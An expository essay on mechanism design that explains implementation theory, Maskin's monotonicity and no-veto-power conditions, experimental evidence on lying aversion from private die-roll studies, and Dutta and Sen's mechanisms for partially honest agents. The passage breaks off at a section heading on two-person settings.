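# Using honesty and other behavioural preferences in mechanism design

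## Mechanisms, messages and unwanted equilibria

Mechanism design is the branch of economic theory that studies how to choose the rules for a decision when the people who know the relevant facts have interests of their own. Most economists start from an institution, such as a market or a voting system, and work out what results it will have. In his Nobel lecture, *Mechanism Design*, Maskin (2007) called the field the "engineering" side of economic theory because its practitioners start from the result they want and look for an institution that would produce it. Leonid Hurwicz formalised the subject in papers from 1960 and 1972.

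The standard theory assumes that people care only about what the decision gives them. Many people also dislike lying, retaliate when harmed, or care somewhat about how others fare. Designers can sometimes use these motives to achieve results that the standard theory rules out, but ignoring them can lead to bad outcomes that the designers didn't expect.

### Three witnesses and a field

Two neighbours, Carol and Dan, both claim a field. Three witnesses know whose it is, but the judge does not. The witnesses each write down a name at the same time, and the judge gives the field to whoever gets at least two votes.

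The judge here is the designer. The *state* is who owns the field, either Carol or Dan. A *message* is anything the rules allow a witness to submit, in this case one of the two names. The *mechanism* is the set of permitted messages and the rule that turns them into an outcome. The *social choice function* f gives the outcome the judge wants in each state θ, so f(θ) awards the field to its owner.

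Each witness reports the state itself, so this is a *direct mechanism*. The term also covers mechanisms in which people know different things and each reports only their own information. For example, each witness might privately know whether they are impartial or a friend of Dan's. This private information is called the person's *type*.

Suppose for now that all three witnesses are impartial, meaning that each cares only that the field goes to its real owner, Carol. If all three write "Carol", she gets it. If all three write "Dan", he gets it, and no witness can prevent this alone, since one switch to "Carol" still leaves the vote at two to one. A *Nash equilibrium* is a pattern of behaviour in which nobody can gain by changing only their own message. The unanimous lie is one, even though all three witnesses dislike the outcome. *Implementation Theory* (Maskin and Sjostrom, 2002) describes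 the general problem. If at least three people know the state and the designer disregards a lone dissenter, unanimous truth is an equilibrium, but so are many false reports.

Three impartial witnesses would probably never all tell the same lie. But if all three are friends of Dan's and want him to have the field whoever owns it, the unanimous lie gives them what they want. Unanimous truth is still an equilibrium, because a single friend who writes "Dan" is outvoted by the two who write "Carol". A judge who checks only whether the truth is an equilibrium would therefore wrongly approve this court.

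### One good equilibrium or only good ones

That judge has asked for *partial implementation*, which means that in every state, some equilibrium gives the right outcome. *Full implementation* means that in every state, every equilibrium does. Novikov (2026) uses these terms in *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory*, a survey of sixty years of work; some authors say "weak" instead of "partial". An equilibrium that gives some other outcome, like the unanimous lie, is an *unwanted equilibrium*.

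The difference matters for the best-known tool in the field, the revelation principle, by which a designer can replace any mechanism with a direct one that has a truthful equilibrium. The principle does not settle what else people might do in the new mechanism. *Principal Revelations of the Revelation Principle* (Whitmeyer, 2026), which calls the revelation principle a "principle of optimism", proved that the replacement is harmless in every environment only if the designer assumes that people will play the equilibrium the designer likes best.

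### Dominance, deletion and beliefs

In a Nash equilibrium each person's message is best given what the others in fact send. A *dominant strategy* is best whatever they send. For an impartial witness, naming the real owner is *weakly dominant*: it settles the matter if the other two disagree and makes no difference if they agree, so it never does worse than a lie and sometimes does better. In a direct mechanism where people report their types, truth is dominant if

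uᵢ(f(θᵢ, θ₋ᵢ), θᵢ) ≥ uᵢ(f(θᵢ′, θ₋ᵢ), θᵢ)

for every person i, true type θᵢ, false report θᵢ′ and set of reports θ₋ᵢ from the others, where uᵢ is person i's payoff. The sign is "at least as good as", and unwanted equilibria get in through the ties.

A *strictly dominant* strategy does better than every alternative in every case. The judge could make truth-telling strictly dominant by hearing only one of the three witnesses, chosen for being impartial. A lie from that witness would always give the field to the wrong neighbour, so the unwanted equilibrium disappears. But the judge then has to know which witness is impartial.

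*Iterated deletion of dominated strategies* extends this reasoning. It deletes every message that is worse than some other message whatever the other participants do, then repeats the process on the messages that remain. Suppose the first of three witnesses is impartial and decides the case alone, the second gets a small payment for agreeing with the first, and the third gets one for agreeing with the second. Lying is strictly worse for the first witness, so the first round deletes it. The second witness can then earn the payment only by telling the truth, so the second round deletes lying for that witness, and the third round does the same for the third.

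Deleting weakly dominated messages would remove the lie from the majority vote in a single round, but weak dominance is less reliable than strict dominance. Maskin and Sjostrom cite work by Cabrales and Ponti in which evolutionary adjustment can lead to the wrong equilibrium of a mechanism that relies on weak dominance. Kartik, Tercieux and Holden (2013), in *Simple Mechanisms and Preferences for Honesty*, prefer deleting only strictly dominated messages because the predictions still hold when people are slightly unsure of the facts, while those of many refinements of Nash equilibrium do not.

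Whitmeyer's proof contains a case where the lie is much harder to eliminate. Two people each know a private type, 0 or 1, and report it. Each gets 0 if both tell the truth or both lie, and −1 if only one lies. A person who abandons the joint lie alone loses, whereas the lone honest witness merely gains nothing. Whitmeyer removes the lie by adding a third message that is strictly better than lying and, once lies are eliminated, strictly worse than the truth. Nobody sends this message in equilibrium, but no direct mechanism can do this in that setting. Alternatively, if the designer can use payments freely, types are independent and payoffs are additive in money, a direct mechanism with truth as its only equilibrium can come as close as the designer likes to the original result.

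All of this supposes that people know a good deal about one another. *Robust implementation* means that the mechanism works whatever the participants believe about each other. Bergemann and Morris (2009), in *Robust Implementation in Direct Mechanisms*, define a strong form of it. They repeatedly delete every message that is not a best reply to any belief about the others' types and remaining messages, and they require that the surviving messages always give the right outcome. This is equivalent to requiring that every equilibrium give the right outcome under every possible pattern of beliefs. Hearing one impartial witness meets this requirement, but the majority vote does not, because a witness who expects two votes for Dan loses nothing by adding a third.

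Other authors use "robust" more loosely, for a mechanism that has a good equilibrium whatever the participants believe (an ex post equilibrium). A mechanism can be robust in this sense and still have unwanted equilibria, as the majority vote does with impartial witnesses. *Lies, Labels, and Mechanisms* (Brown, Park and Velez, 2026) studies a hiring problem in which every mechanism that is robust in this sense has an unwanted equilibrium.

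### Maskin's two conditions

In the 1970s, Maskin largely worked out which social choice functions a designer can fully implement in Nash equilibrium. He published the result in *Nash Equilibrium and Welfare Optimality* (1999).

The first condition is *monotonicity*. Suppose an outcome is right in one state, and in moving to a second state it does not fall in anybody's ranking relative to any other outcome. Then it must still be right in the second state. In symbols, with uᵢ(a, θ) for person i's payoff from outcome a in state θ: if, for every person i and every outcome b,

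uᵢ(f(θ), θ) ≥ uᵢ(b, θ) implies uᵢ(f(θ), θ′) ≥ uᵢ(b, θ′),

then f(θ′) = f(θ).

To see why full implementation requires this, suppose a mechanism fully implements f and has an equilibrium in state θ that leads to f(θ). Each person likes f(θ) at least as much as any outcome they could reach by changing only their own message. If f(θ) does not fall in anyone's ranking when the state changes to θ′, that remains true, so the same messages are an equilibrium in θ′. Every equilibrium of the mechanism leads to a right outcome, so f(θ) must also be right in θ′.

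In an example from Maskin's lecture, an energy authority must pick one fuel for Alice and Bob. In state 1, Alice ranks gas first, then oil, coal and nuclear power, while Bob ranks nuclear power first, then oil, coal and gas. In state 2, Alice ranks nuclear power above coal, and nothing else changes. The authority wants oil in state 1 and nuclear power in state 2. Oil has not fallen in either ranking, so no mechanism can do what the authority wants.

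Equivalently, whenever two states θ and θ′ call for different outcomes, there must be someone who likes f(θ) at least as much as some other outcome b in state θ but strictly prefers b to f(θ) in state θ′. *Correlated equilibrium implementation* (2025) calls this person a "whistle-blower". Any impartial witness can play this role, preferring that Carol get the field when she owns it and that Dan get it when he does.

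The second condition is *no veto power*: if everyone except possibly one person ranks an outcome at the top, that outcome must be right. With n people,

if uᵢ(a, θ) ≥ uᵢ(b, θ) for every outcome b and for at least n − 1 of the people i, then f(θ) = a.

The judge's aim satisfies the condition when all three witnesses are impartial. If two of them are Dan's friends, the aim violates it, because those two put Dan first even when the field is Carol's. When people are dividing goods that everyone wants more of, the condition always holds, because no two people agree on who should have the most.

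Maskin's theorem is that with three or more people, monotonicity and no veto power together are enough for Nash implementation. The proof constructs a mechanism whose main rule applies when everyone but one person agrees on a state and that person asks for a different outcome. The dissenter gets that outcome only if it would make them no better off in the state the others report. A friend of Dan's who asks for Dan is refused, since the friend would ask for Dan in any state. An impartial witness who asks for Dan while the others say "Carol owns it" gets Dan, because an impartial person would want that only if the others were lying. With only two people this rule can fail, because when they disagree the designer may not be able to tell which one is lying.

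This suggests a rule for three impartial witnesses under which a unanimous answer stands and otherwise the answer given by only one witness wins. Suppose Carol is the owner. A unanimous "Dan" is not an equilibrium, because any witness can overturn it by switching to Carol and wants to. Two votes for Carol and one for Dan would give Dan the field, but any witness could prevent that by switching, so this is not an equilibrium either. Every equilibrium in which witnesses do not randomise therefore gives Carol her field. The rule is unsuitable for a court, where one confused witness would make her lose the land, but it shows that the majority vote was at fault and that the judge's aim was achievable.

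### Facts on which nobody's preferences depend

Mechanisms of this kind cannot achieve some aims. *Implementation with partial provability* (Ben-Porath and Lipman, 2012) gives the example of a personal injury trial in which the judge wants the compensation to equal the damage. The plaintiff and defendant both know how large the damage was, but whatever its size, the plaintiff wants more money and the defendant wants to pay less. Each person therefore ranks the possible awards the same way for a small injury as for a large one, so monotonicity requires the award to be the same in both cases. More directly, if neither the preferences nor the available messages change with the state, the two parties play the same game in both states, so the equilibria are also the same.

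The same holds for three witnesses who each have a fixed favourite or do not care who gets the field. Replacing Nash equilibrium with a refinement, a stricter account of how people play, does not help either. Maskin and Sjostrom point out that under any refinement, two states can lead to different outcomes only if someone ranks some pair of outcomes differently in the two states.

Ben-Porath and Lipman's remedy is hard evidence. A hospital bill that exists only if the injury was serious makes the two states different games, because one message is available only in the serious state. An intrinsic dislike of lying could have a similar effect, since "Dan owns it" is a lie in one state and the truth in the other.

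### Payoffs that depend on the message

The standard theory does not allow for a preference for honesty. Kartik and Tercieux (2011), in *Implementation with Evidence*, describe its messages as "cheap talk", meaning that they matter to the sender only through the outcome. According to *The Paradox of Strategic Altruism* (2026), most if not all work on full implementation also assumes that people maximise their own gain.

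In theory, therefore, the wording of the messages cannot matter. If the judge replaced "Carol owns it" and "Dan owns it" with "Option A" and "Option B" and kept the same voting rule, the game would be the same. Brown and colleagues treat two such versions of a mechanism as strategically equivalent, and test whether people behave the same way in both. Maskin and Sjostrom had already remarked that behaviour in experiments varies with "irrelevant" features such as the labelling of strategies. A wrong answer to a *concrete question* such as "Who owns the field?" is a lie, because the witness knows the true answer, whereas choosing a *neutral label* such as "Option B" cannot be a lie.

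Theorists have modelled a dislike of lying in two ways. In the weaker version, honesty only breaks ties. A *partially honest* agent, as defined in Dutta and Sen's *Nash Implementation with Partially Honest Individuals* (2011), lies when that brings a better outcome and otherwise tells the truth. The stronger version is a *lying cost*, which is subtracted from the person's other payoffs. Someone who sends message m in state θ and gets outcome a receives uᵢ(a, θ) − cᵢ(m, θ), where cᵢ is zero for a true message. Kartik and Tercieux consider both a cost too small to outweigh any real gain and one so large that no gain could outweigh it. In the second case the designer can believe whatever that person reports.

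A preference for honesty that only breaks ties is enough to rule out the unanimous lie in the majority vote, because each witness can switch to the truth without changing who gets the field. Dutta and Sen build their mechanism on this. But if Dan offers each witness 100 for writing his name, a partially honest witness takes the money, as does one with a lying cost of 5, while a witness with a lying cost of 150 turns it down. A partially honest person in Whitmeyer's pair of reporters would also go on lying, because they would lose 1 by telling the truth alone. If just one of the two had a lying cost above 1, the joint lie would break down, since that person would tell the truth whatever the other did, and the other would then lose 1 by lying.

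## Private die rolls: how much people give up to avoid lying

A designer who wants to rely on lying costs needs to know how large they are and how many people have them. This is hard to measure because researchers usually cannot tell who lied. Economists therefore ask people to make a random draw in private and report the result. The experimenter does not see the draws but knows how often each result should come up, and can detect lying by comparing those frequencies with the whole group's reports.

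Suppose 600 people each roll a die unseen, and anyone who reports a six gets a prize. If everyone is honest, about 100 people report a six. If 250 people do, about 150 of the 500 who rolled something else have lied, or 30%. In general, if honest people win with probability p, a share s of the group claims the prize, and nobody who has won it fails to claim it, then the share of liars among those who did not win is

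(s − p) / (1 − p).

Chance makes this estimate slightly imprecise. The number of real sixes in 600 rolls usually falls between 82 and 118, which puts the share of liars between 27% and 32%. But any single reported six may be real, so no one can be caught lying, and someone who cares only about money should always report a six.

### Honest people, full liars and partial liars

*Lies in Disguise* (Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi, 2008) introduced this design with students in Zurich. Each student rolled a die and typed in the first number that came up. Numbers one to five paid that many Swiss francs, each worth about 80 US cents, and a six paid nothing. The experimenters stayed out of the room. They told the students to keep rolling to check that the die was fair, so nobody could tell the first roll from the number left showing on the desk.

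| Francs claimed | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| If everyone were honest (%) | 16.7 | 16.7 | 16.7 | 16.7 | 16.7 | 16.7 |
| 389 students, first time (%) | 6.4 | 7.2 | 11.6 | 12.6 | 27.2 | 35.0 |
| 111 students, second time (%) | 4.5 | 3.6 | 5.4 | 9.0 | 25.2 | 52.3 |

Students who reported a six, which paid nothing, were almost certainly honest, since any other report would have paid more. About one honest student in six would roll a six, so the first-time figure of 6.4% implies that about 6 × 6.4% = 39% of the students were honest. The formula above gives the share who would always claim the maximum as (35.0 − 16.7) / (5/6) = 22%. Both figures are upper limits. The remaining two fifths lie after some rolls and not others, or lie by less than they could. At least one student in ten claimed 4 francs after rolling something else, and so gave up a franc they could have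 claimed.

Some of this restraint could come from a wish not to look greedy. To check, Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi let 34 other students choose a payment from 0 to 5 francs without rolling a die. Of these, 85% took the full 5, so that wish explains only a little of the restraint.

The students who came back for a second session lied more. By the same calculations, only 27% of them were honest and up to 42% were full liars. The first-session reports of those who reported a low number the second time were almost exactly what honest rolling would produce, which suggests that a core of people stays honest.

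### Three quarters of the possible gain

Many researchers have since repeated the experiment with dice, coins and draws from an urn. Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond (2019), in *Preferences for Truth-telling*, pooled 90 such studies, with 44,390 people in 47 countries. They put all reports on a scale from −1 (the worst-paid report) to +1 (the best-paid report), with 0 as the average that honest people would earn. A group of people who cared only about money would score +1.

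The average score was 0.234, so people gave up about three quarters of what they could have gained by lying. If prizes range from $0 to $1 and honest people would average 50 cents, people take home 62 cents on average. They forgo 38 cents, which is more than the 28 cents people typically give away in dictator games, where one person decides how much of a sum to share with another.

The score measures how much money people gain by lying, not how many people lie. For a coin toss, 0.234 means that 23% of those who lost claimed to have won. With a die, the same score could come from a few people lying fully or many people lying a little. The Zurich students averaged about 3.5 francs on their first try, compared with an expected 2.5 if everyone were honest and 5 if everyone lied fully. Their score was about 0.41, well above the average.

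Reports follow much the same pattern across the pooled studies. People report almost every possible number, and they report better-paid numbers more often. In draws with six results, the second-best number nearly always gets more than one-sixth of the reports.

### Three models of lying aversion

Abeler and colleagues found eleven models that fit this pattern. Three ideas matter most for a designer. In the formulas below, θ is the number a person rolled, and m is both the number they report and the payment they receive.

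The simplest is a *fixed cost* of lying:

u = m if m = θ, and u = m − c if m ≠ θ.

If every lie has the same cost, c = 3.5, people who rolled a one or a two lie, because claiming a six gains them 5 or 4. Everyone else tells the truth. Liars always claim the maximum because a bigger lie costs no more, so this model does not explain the partial liars.

In the next model the cost *grows with the size of the lie*, for example

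u = m − k(m − θ)².

With k = 1/4, the best lie is two steps above the truth, so a one becomes a three and a three becomes a five. Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi argued that a rule like this cannot explain why the second-best number is so popular, because people who roll a three move up to five but those who roll a five move up to six. Combining the two costs does explain it. If every lie also costs a fixed 0.8, a lie of one step is no longer worthwhile, so people who rolled a five report it truthfully, those who rolled a three also report five, and a third of all reports are fives.

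The third model adds a *wish to be seen as honest*:

u = m − c·[m ≠ θ] − r·Λ(m).

[m ≠ θ] is 1 for a lie and 0 for the truth, Λ(m) is the share of liars among the people who report m, and r is how much the person minds looking like a liar. The last term applies to honest people too, because someone who really rolled a six still looks suspicious.

Abeler and colleagues worked through a version with c = 3 and with r spread evenly between 0 and 12. In equilibrium, 15% of the people who report a five are liars, and 37% of those who report a six. Consider three people who each rolled a one, for whom the truth is worth 1:

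- With r = 2, claiming a six is worth 6 − 3 − 0.7 = 2.3, and this person lies fully.
- With r = 6, a six is worth only 0.8 and a five is worth 5 − 3 − 0.9 = 1.1, so this person claims a five.
- With r = 10, even a five is worth only 0.5, and this person tells the truth.

The person in the middle tells lies that are harder to spot. The model predicts that 20% of reports will be fives and 27% sixes, close to the averages in the pooled studies.

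The models predict different behaviour if the designer can observe the rolls. If people dislike all lies equally, or dislike larger lies more, observation should not change their behaviour, because their dislike depends only on the roll and the report. If people want to look honest, more of them should tell the truth, because observation exposes every lie, whatever its size. Telling a smaller lie no longer helps people look honest, so those who still lie should claim the maximum unless they also dislike larger lies more.

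### Testing the models

Abeler and colleagues tested these predictions on 1,610 students in Nottingham and Oxford. In one experiment the students drew a number from 1 to 10 and were to take that many pounds. One group drew a chip by hand, and no one else saw it. The other group drew on a computer that recorded the result. They took their coins from an envelope at a desk they had chosen, so the experimenters could tell that someone at a given desk had lied, but not who it was. Reports were considerably lower in the recorded group, even though its members were anonymous. This contradicts the models in which people dislike only the lie itself.

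Nobody in the recorded group reported a number below the one they drew. About 60% of the liars claimed the full £10, and the other 40% claimed less. A fixed aversion to lying and a wish to look honest cannot together explain these partial lies, so the size of the lie probably matters to some people as well.

In another experiment, students drew a chip marked 4 or 10 and received the number of pounds they reported. In one group, 10% of the chips were tens, and in the other, 60%. The researchers chose the group sizes so that about 131 students in each should have drawn a four. Only 80 reported a four in the first group and 43 in the second, so about 39% and 67% of the students who drew a four had lied. If people's dislike of lying depended only on the draw and the report, the share would be the same in both groups. The wish to look honest explains the gap, because a claim of ten is much more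 believable when most of the chips are tens.

A third experiment tested whether people lie because they think others do. The researchers led one group to expect that 41% of participants would report a ten, and another group to expect 62%. The students in the second group were no more likely to claim a ten (49%, against 55% in the first group). The experiment could have missed an effect smaller than 15 percentage points, but a version of the model in which people imitate other liars predicted a rise of 21 points.

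Only two of the eleven models passed all the tests. In both, people are averse to lying and care about their reputation. In one, they want others to believe that they told the truth, and in the other, they want others to believe that they are averse to lying. Gneezy, Kajackaite and Sobel (2018) independently reached a similar result in *Lying Aversion and the Size of the Lie*. In their experiment, partial lying was more common when the experimenter could not observe the draw and when the best result was less likely.

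### Higher stakes and different people

In the pooled studies, where the possible gain from lying runs from a few cents to $50, the stakes made almost no difference. If lying had a fixed cost in money, people would lie more as the stakes rose, because someone who gives up $3 to stay honest would not give up $300. An extra dollar changed the average score by −0.005 when Abeler and colleagues compared different studies and by +0.003 when they compared groups within the same study. Even at the second rate, an extra $50 would raise the score by only 0.15. Kajackaite and Gneezy (2017), in *Incentives and cheating*, paid between $1 and $50 for reporting a five and also found that larger prizes did not increase lying in this game.

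Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi found no significant change when they tripled the payments, and suggested that a larger gain may also make a lie feel worse. If so, a designer should expect a person's lying cost, such as the 5 or 150 in the example of Dan's bribes, to vary with the sum at stake. No experiment in the pool had stakes close to the value of a field.

Behaviour differs between countries, but only by a fairly small amount. Knowing the country raised the share of variation that Abeler and colleagues could explain from 37% to 46%. About half of the people in the pool were students, and the rest included children, bankers and nuns. People also behaved much the same when the money came from another participant instead of the experimenter, as it did in nearly a dozen studies.

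Data Colada, a blog that has published evidence behind several retractions in dishonesty research, has criticised averages of this kind. In a post on a different meta-analysis from 2019, it argued that even studies in which people privately flip a coin differ too much to combine meaningfully. This is a good reason not to treat 0.234 as a constant, but it does less to weaken the finding that most groups stay well short of full lying, which holds in study after study.

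### Lies that two people share

Each witness in the court knows whether the others are lying, but this may not keep liars in check, because the other witnesses may also profit from the lie. Weisel and Shalvi (2015), in *The collaborative roots of corruption*, studied this case with pairs of participants in Germany. Player A rolled a die in private and reported the number. Player B saw A's report, rolled another die in private and reported that number. If the two reports matched, each player received that many euros, and otherwise neither received anything. Each pair played 20 rounds.

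Honest pairs would match in 16.7% of rounds, but these pairs reported a match in 81.5%. The formula for the six implies that B lied in about 78% of the rounds in which the dice did not match. Participants who played both roles alone reported a match in 55% of rounds, which implies that they lied in about 46% of the rounds without a match. Half of the B players reported a match in all 20 rounds. In five pairs, A reported a six in every round and B always reported a match.

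When B received €1 whatever happened, matches fell to about 41%. That is still far above the honest rate, so some people lied purely for their partner's benefit. Giving A the fixed euro instead reduced matches by nearly as much, although only B decided whether the numbers matched.

A British replication gave similar results, and doubling the payments did not change them. *Cost-free charity facilitates dishonesty in a dice-rolling experiment* cites another replication, by Wouda and colleagues, which found the same pattern but a smaller effect.

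*Collaborative Dishonesty* (Leib, Köbis and colleagues, 2021) pooled 123 experimental treatments in which groups could lie for profit, with 10,923 participants. Groups lied more when the incentives were high, unlike people lying alone. They also lied more when no third party suffered, and when they had more men or younger members. People lied more when their partners did, and lying increased over the rounds. In one task, which closely resembles the court, three people see the same die roll, can discuss it in a chat, and earn money only if they all report the same number.

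Paying people to agree can therefore reward a joint lie. The payments for agreement in the court were safe only because the first witness was impartial and decided the case alone. Letting people stay silent may also help. Charness and Grieco, in *Blue lies*, studied lies that benefit both the liar and the liar's group, and found far fewer of them when people had that option.

### What a designer may assume

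For a first, private report with modest sums at stake, a designer can reasonably assume that up to two fifths of people will be honest even though lying pays, about one fifth will lie as much as they can, and the rest will do something in between. Judging by the Zurich figures, people who know the situation well include fewer honest people and perhaps twice as many full liars. The pooled studies do not confirm this, since reports in them were slightly lower when decisions were repeated. If people can agree on a lie that pays all of them, a designer should expect most of them to tell it.

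Laboratory behaviour carries over to ordinary life to some extent. Abeler and colleagues cite studies in which people who cheated in private draws were also more likely to misbehave at school or commit fraud on public transport. This does not show that the same share of people will lie elsewhere. Leib and colleagues found less joint lying in field studies than in laboratories. But lying can also be easier to excuse outside the laboratory. In a private draw, people have to give one number and know whether it is true, whereas a taxpayer or an expert witness can leave something out, answer vaguely or find a story that makes a convenient answer seem fair. Dishonest people may also seek out a mechanism that trusts its participants, and a laboratory will not detect this if its students signed up for something else.

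Many mechanisms need only one honest person in a group, which is more likely than any particular person being honest. If each of three witnesses independently has a 39% chance of being honest at a cost, the chance that at least one of them is honest is 1 − 0.61³, or 77%. With the 27% found among returning students, the chance is 61% for three witnesses and 96% for ten. Partially honest people, who need only prefer the truth when a lie brings them nothing, are probably more common than people who are honest at a cost, because lying nearly always paid in these experiments. The calculation fails if the witnesses can talk to one another beforehand and all stand to gain from the same lie.

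## Dutta and Sen's mechanism: one partially honest person among three or more

Even when a group almost certainly contains an honest person, the designer rarely knows who it is, and one honest report among many usually changes nothing. Dutta and Sen's mechanism can still use that person's honesty. It works for groups of three or more and needs only one partially honest member, someone who prefers to tell the truth but will lie for any real gain.

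### A preference over messages

In the standard theory people rank outcomes. Dutta and Sen let them rank combinations of messages instead, so that a person can prefer one message to another even if both lead to the same outcome. Let g(m) be the outcome that a mechanism gives when people send the messages m, and let m₋ᵢ be the messages of everyone except person i. Each message contains a report of the state, and the message counts as true if that report is true. In state θ, a partially honest person i strictly prefers a true message mᵢ to a false message mᵢ′ whenever

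uᵢ(g(mᵢ, m₋ᵢ), θ) ≥ uᵢ(g(mᵢ′, m₋ᵢ), θ).

In every other comparison, person i looks only at the outcomes, so they differ from an ordinary self-interested person only when they find the two outcomes equally good.

### One honest person is enough

Dutta and Sen show in their Theorem 1 that if there are three or more people and at least one is partially honest, a designer can implement in Nash equilibrium every rule that satisfies no veto power. Monotonicity, the more demanding of Maskin's two conditions, is no longer necessary. The theorem also covers rules that accept several outcomes in the same state, and the equilibrium outcomes are then exactly the acceptable ones.

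For example, three partners, Ann, Ben and Cleo, share a bonus of $90. One of them won a big contract, and the owner of the firm wants that person to get $50 and the other two $20 each. The partners know who won it, but the owner does not. Each partner wants as much money as possible whoever won the contract, so no mechanism can achieve the owner's aim if they care only about money. (Dutta and Sen identify the state with people's rankings of the outcomes, but their proof works equally well for a fact that affects nobody's ranking.)

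Each person writes down a state, an outcome and a positive whole number. Two rules then settle the outcome:

- If everyone, or everyone but one, writes the same state and the same outcome, and that outcome is right for that state, it takes effect.
- Otherwise, the person with the highest number gets the outcome they wrote down. If there is a tie, the tied person who comes first on a fixed list wins.

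Suppose Ann won the contract. If all three write "Ann won" and the matching split, nobody can change the outcome alone, because the other two still agree. Nobody can gain by lying, so this is an equilibrium.

Now suppose all three write "Ben won" and give Ben the $50. Again nobody can change the split alone. But if Cleo is partially honest, she prefers to switch to "Ann won", because she would be telling the truth and still get her $20. Ben profits from the lie, but he would also switch if he were partially honest, because he would keep his $50. The unanimous lie is therefore not an equilibrium, whichever of the three is partially honest.

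In the remaining cases, the messages are not unanimous, or everyone writes an outcome that is wrong for the state they report. At least n − 1 people (two of the three partners) can then each break any remaining agreement, write a very high number and get whatever outcome they like. The messages are therefore an equilibrium only if n − 1 people already have their favourite outcome, and by no veto power that outcome is right. With the bonus, no two partners have the same favourite, so there are no such equilibria.

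Dutta and Sen attribute the result to how little the mechanism responds to any one person. But the proof only shows which patterns of messages are stable. When Cleo abandons the lie, Ben still gets his $50, but he and Ann then compete for the bonus, and either can take all of it. The proof doesn't show how the three would get from there to the truth.

### Rules that fail no veto power

The court with two friends of Dan's shows why the theorem needs the no-veto-power condition, which the judge's aim violates there. If both friends falsely write "Dan owns it", the impartial witness is the only dissenter, and the self-interested friends have no reason to change what they wrote.

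The no-veto-power condition is sufficient for implementation but not necessary. In *Partially-honest Nash implementation*, Lombardi and Yoshihara (2019) found a weaker condition that is both necessary and sufficient for groups of three or more and *unanimous* rules, which accept any outcome that everyone ranks at the top. If all members are partially honest and the designer knows this, every unanimous rule is implementable. The court's rule would therefore be implementable if the two friends were also partially honest, since the impartial witness prevents unanimity for Dan when Carol is the owner.

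One partially honest person is not always enough to implement a unanimous rule. Lombardi and Yoshihara's example is the *core*, the set of outcomes that no group of people can improve on by acting together. There are three people and two states, and the only core outcome is x in the first state and y in the second. In the second state, two of the people do not care what happens, and the third ranks y first and x second. To keep x stable in the first state, the designer must prevent the third person from getting anything better than x by changing their message, so that person can get only x or an outcome they like less in both states. In the second state, they therefore still cannot do better than x. If they are the only partially honest person, they may switch to a true message that also gives x, and the other two have no reason to change their messages. So x remains an equilibrium outcome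 in the second state, when the outcome should be y.

Other rules that violate no veto power can be implemented with one partially honest person. One is the Nash bargaining solution, which divides a good to maximise the product of people's gains. Another is the man-optimal stable matching. A matching of men and women is stable if nobody prefers being single to being with their partner and no man and woman both prefer each other to their partners. The man-optimal stable matching is the one that every man likes best among the stable matchings.

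The choice of mechanism still matters. *Conditions for Stability in Strategic Matching* (2021) studies mechanisms that ask each person for a ranking and produce a matching that is stable under those rankings. It gives an equilibrium in which a man and a woman, both partially honest, submit false rankings, and the resulting matching is unstable under the true preferences. Each of the two would do strictly worse by telling the truth, so their partial honesty has no effect.

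### The trouble with the integer game

The contest for the highest number is called an *integer game*. Matthew Jackson and others have criticised it because every number is weakly dominated by a higher one, so nobody in the contest has a best choice. The contest removes unwanted equilibria because people who enter it can never settle on a number, and we learn little from this about what real people would do.

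Limiting how high the numbers can go brings back bad equilibria. Suppose the highest permitted number is 100 and Ann is first in the tie-breaking order. Each partner correctly reports who won the contract, writes 100 and claims the whole $90. Ann wins the tie and takes all the money, and neither Ben nor Cleo can change this alone. Partial honesty doesn't help, because all three are already telling the truth about the state.

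Theorists sometimes use a *modulo game* instead. Each of n people writes a number from 1 to n, and the remainder when the sum is divided by n determines the winner. This game is finite, but it has an equilibrium in which people choose their numbers at random. Each partner then wins the $90 with probability one third, whatever number they write. Dutta and Sen call such equilibria very natural and point out that theorists exclude them only by assumption.

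Lombardi and Yoshihara give the usual defence of mechanisms of this kind, which is that general results have to rely on them. A proof that covers every rule shows what is possible, and a designer with a specific problem can look for something simpler.

Lombardi and Yoshihara (2011), in an earlier version of *Partially-honest Nash implementation*, cite an experiment by Cabrales and colleagues on a mechanism from this literature, in which 57% of reports were true when there were no fines. If three people each told the truth independently at that rate, at least two of them would do so in about 60% of groups. A designer who needs everyone, or everyone but one, to agree on the truth would often not get that agreement.

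### When everyone is partially honest

Dutta and Sen's Theorem 4 does not use the integer game, but it needs stronger assumptions. Everyone must be partially honest, and the environment must be *separable*. A separable environment has a reference outcome w. For any outcome a and any group J, it also has an outcome that, in every state, the members of J like exactly as much as w and everyone else likes exactly as much as a.

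An exchange economy, in which people divide goods and care only about their own share, is separable. In the reference outcome, nobody receives anything. To give the members of a group J what they would get in that outcome, the designer takes away their shares and leaves the other shares unchanged.

Suppose Ann, Ben and Cleo are dividing 12 apples and 12 loaves. In state 1 Ann prefers apples and Ben prefers loaves, and in state 2 it is the other way round. Cleo likes both equally. The designer wants these shares:

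| | Ann | Ben | Cleo |
|---|---|---|---|
| State 1 | 8 apples | 8 loaves | 4 apples, 4 loaves |
| State 2 | 8 loaves | 8 apples | 4 apples, 4 loaves |

Each person reports only the state. If all three agree, they get the shares for that state. If one person disagrees with the other two, the dissenter gets the share that they would have had by agreeing, and the other two get nothing. With more than two possible states, all three reports may differ, and then nobody gets anything. Ann's share depends on the reports as follows:

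| Ben and Cleo report | Ann reports state 1 | Ann reports state 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Both state 1 | 8 apples | 8 apples |
| Both state 2 | 8 loaves | 8 loaves |
| One state each | Nothing | Nothing |

Ann's report never affects her own share, so if she is partially honest, she strictly prefers to tell the truth whatever Ben and Cleo do. The same holds for Ben and Cleo. If all three are partially honest, truth-telling is therefore strictly dominant for each of them and is the only equilibrium, even if they can randomise their reports. If all three were purely self-interested, every combination of reports would be an equilibrium, including those in which two of them get nothing.

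A mistake in this mechanism hurts everyone except the person who makes it. If Cleo misreports the state, she keeps her apples and loaves while Ann and Ben lose theirs. Someone with a grudge could misreport it on purpose. The proof rules out such spite by assuming that people care only about their own shares.

Separability also fails when people care about a common outcome. If impartial witnesses care whether Carol or Dan gets the field, the judge cannot change the outcome for one witness without changing it for the others. Dutta and Sen note that their condition excludes standard models of public goods, such as a park that everybody uses.

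### Two people

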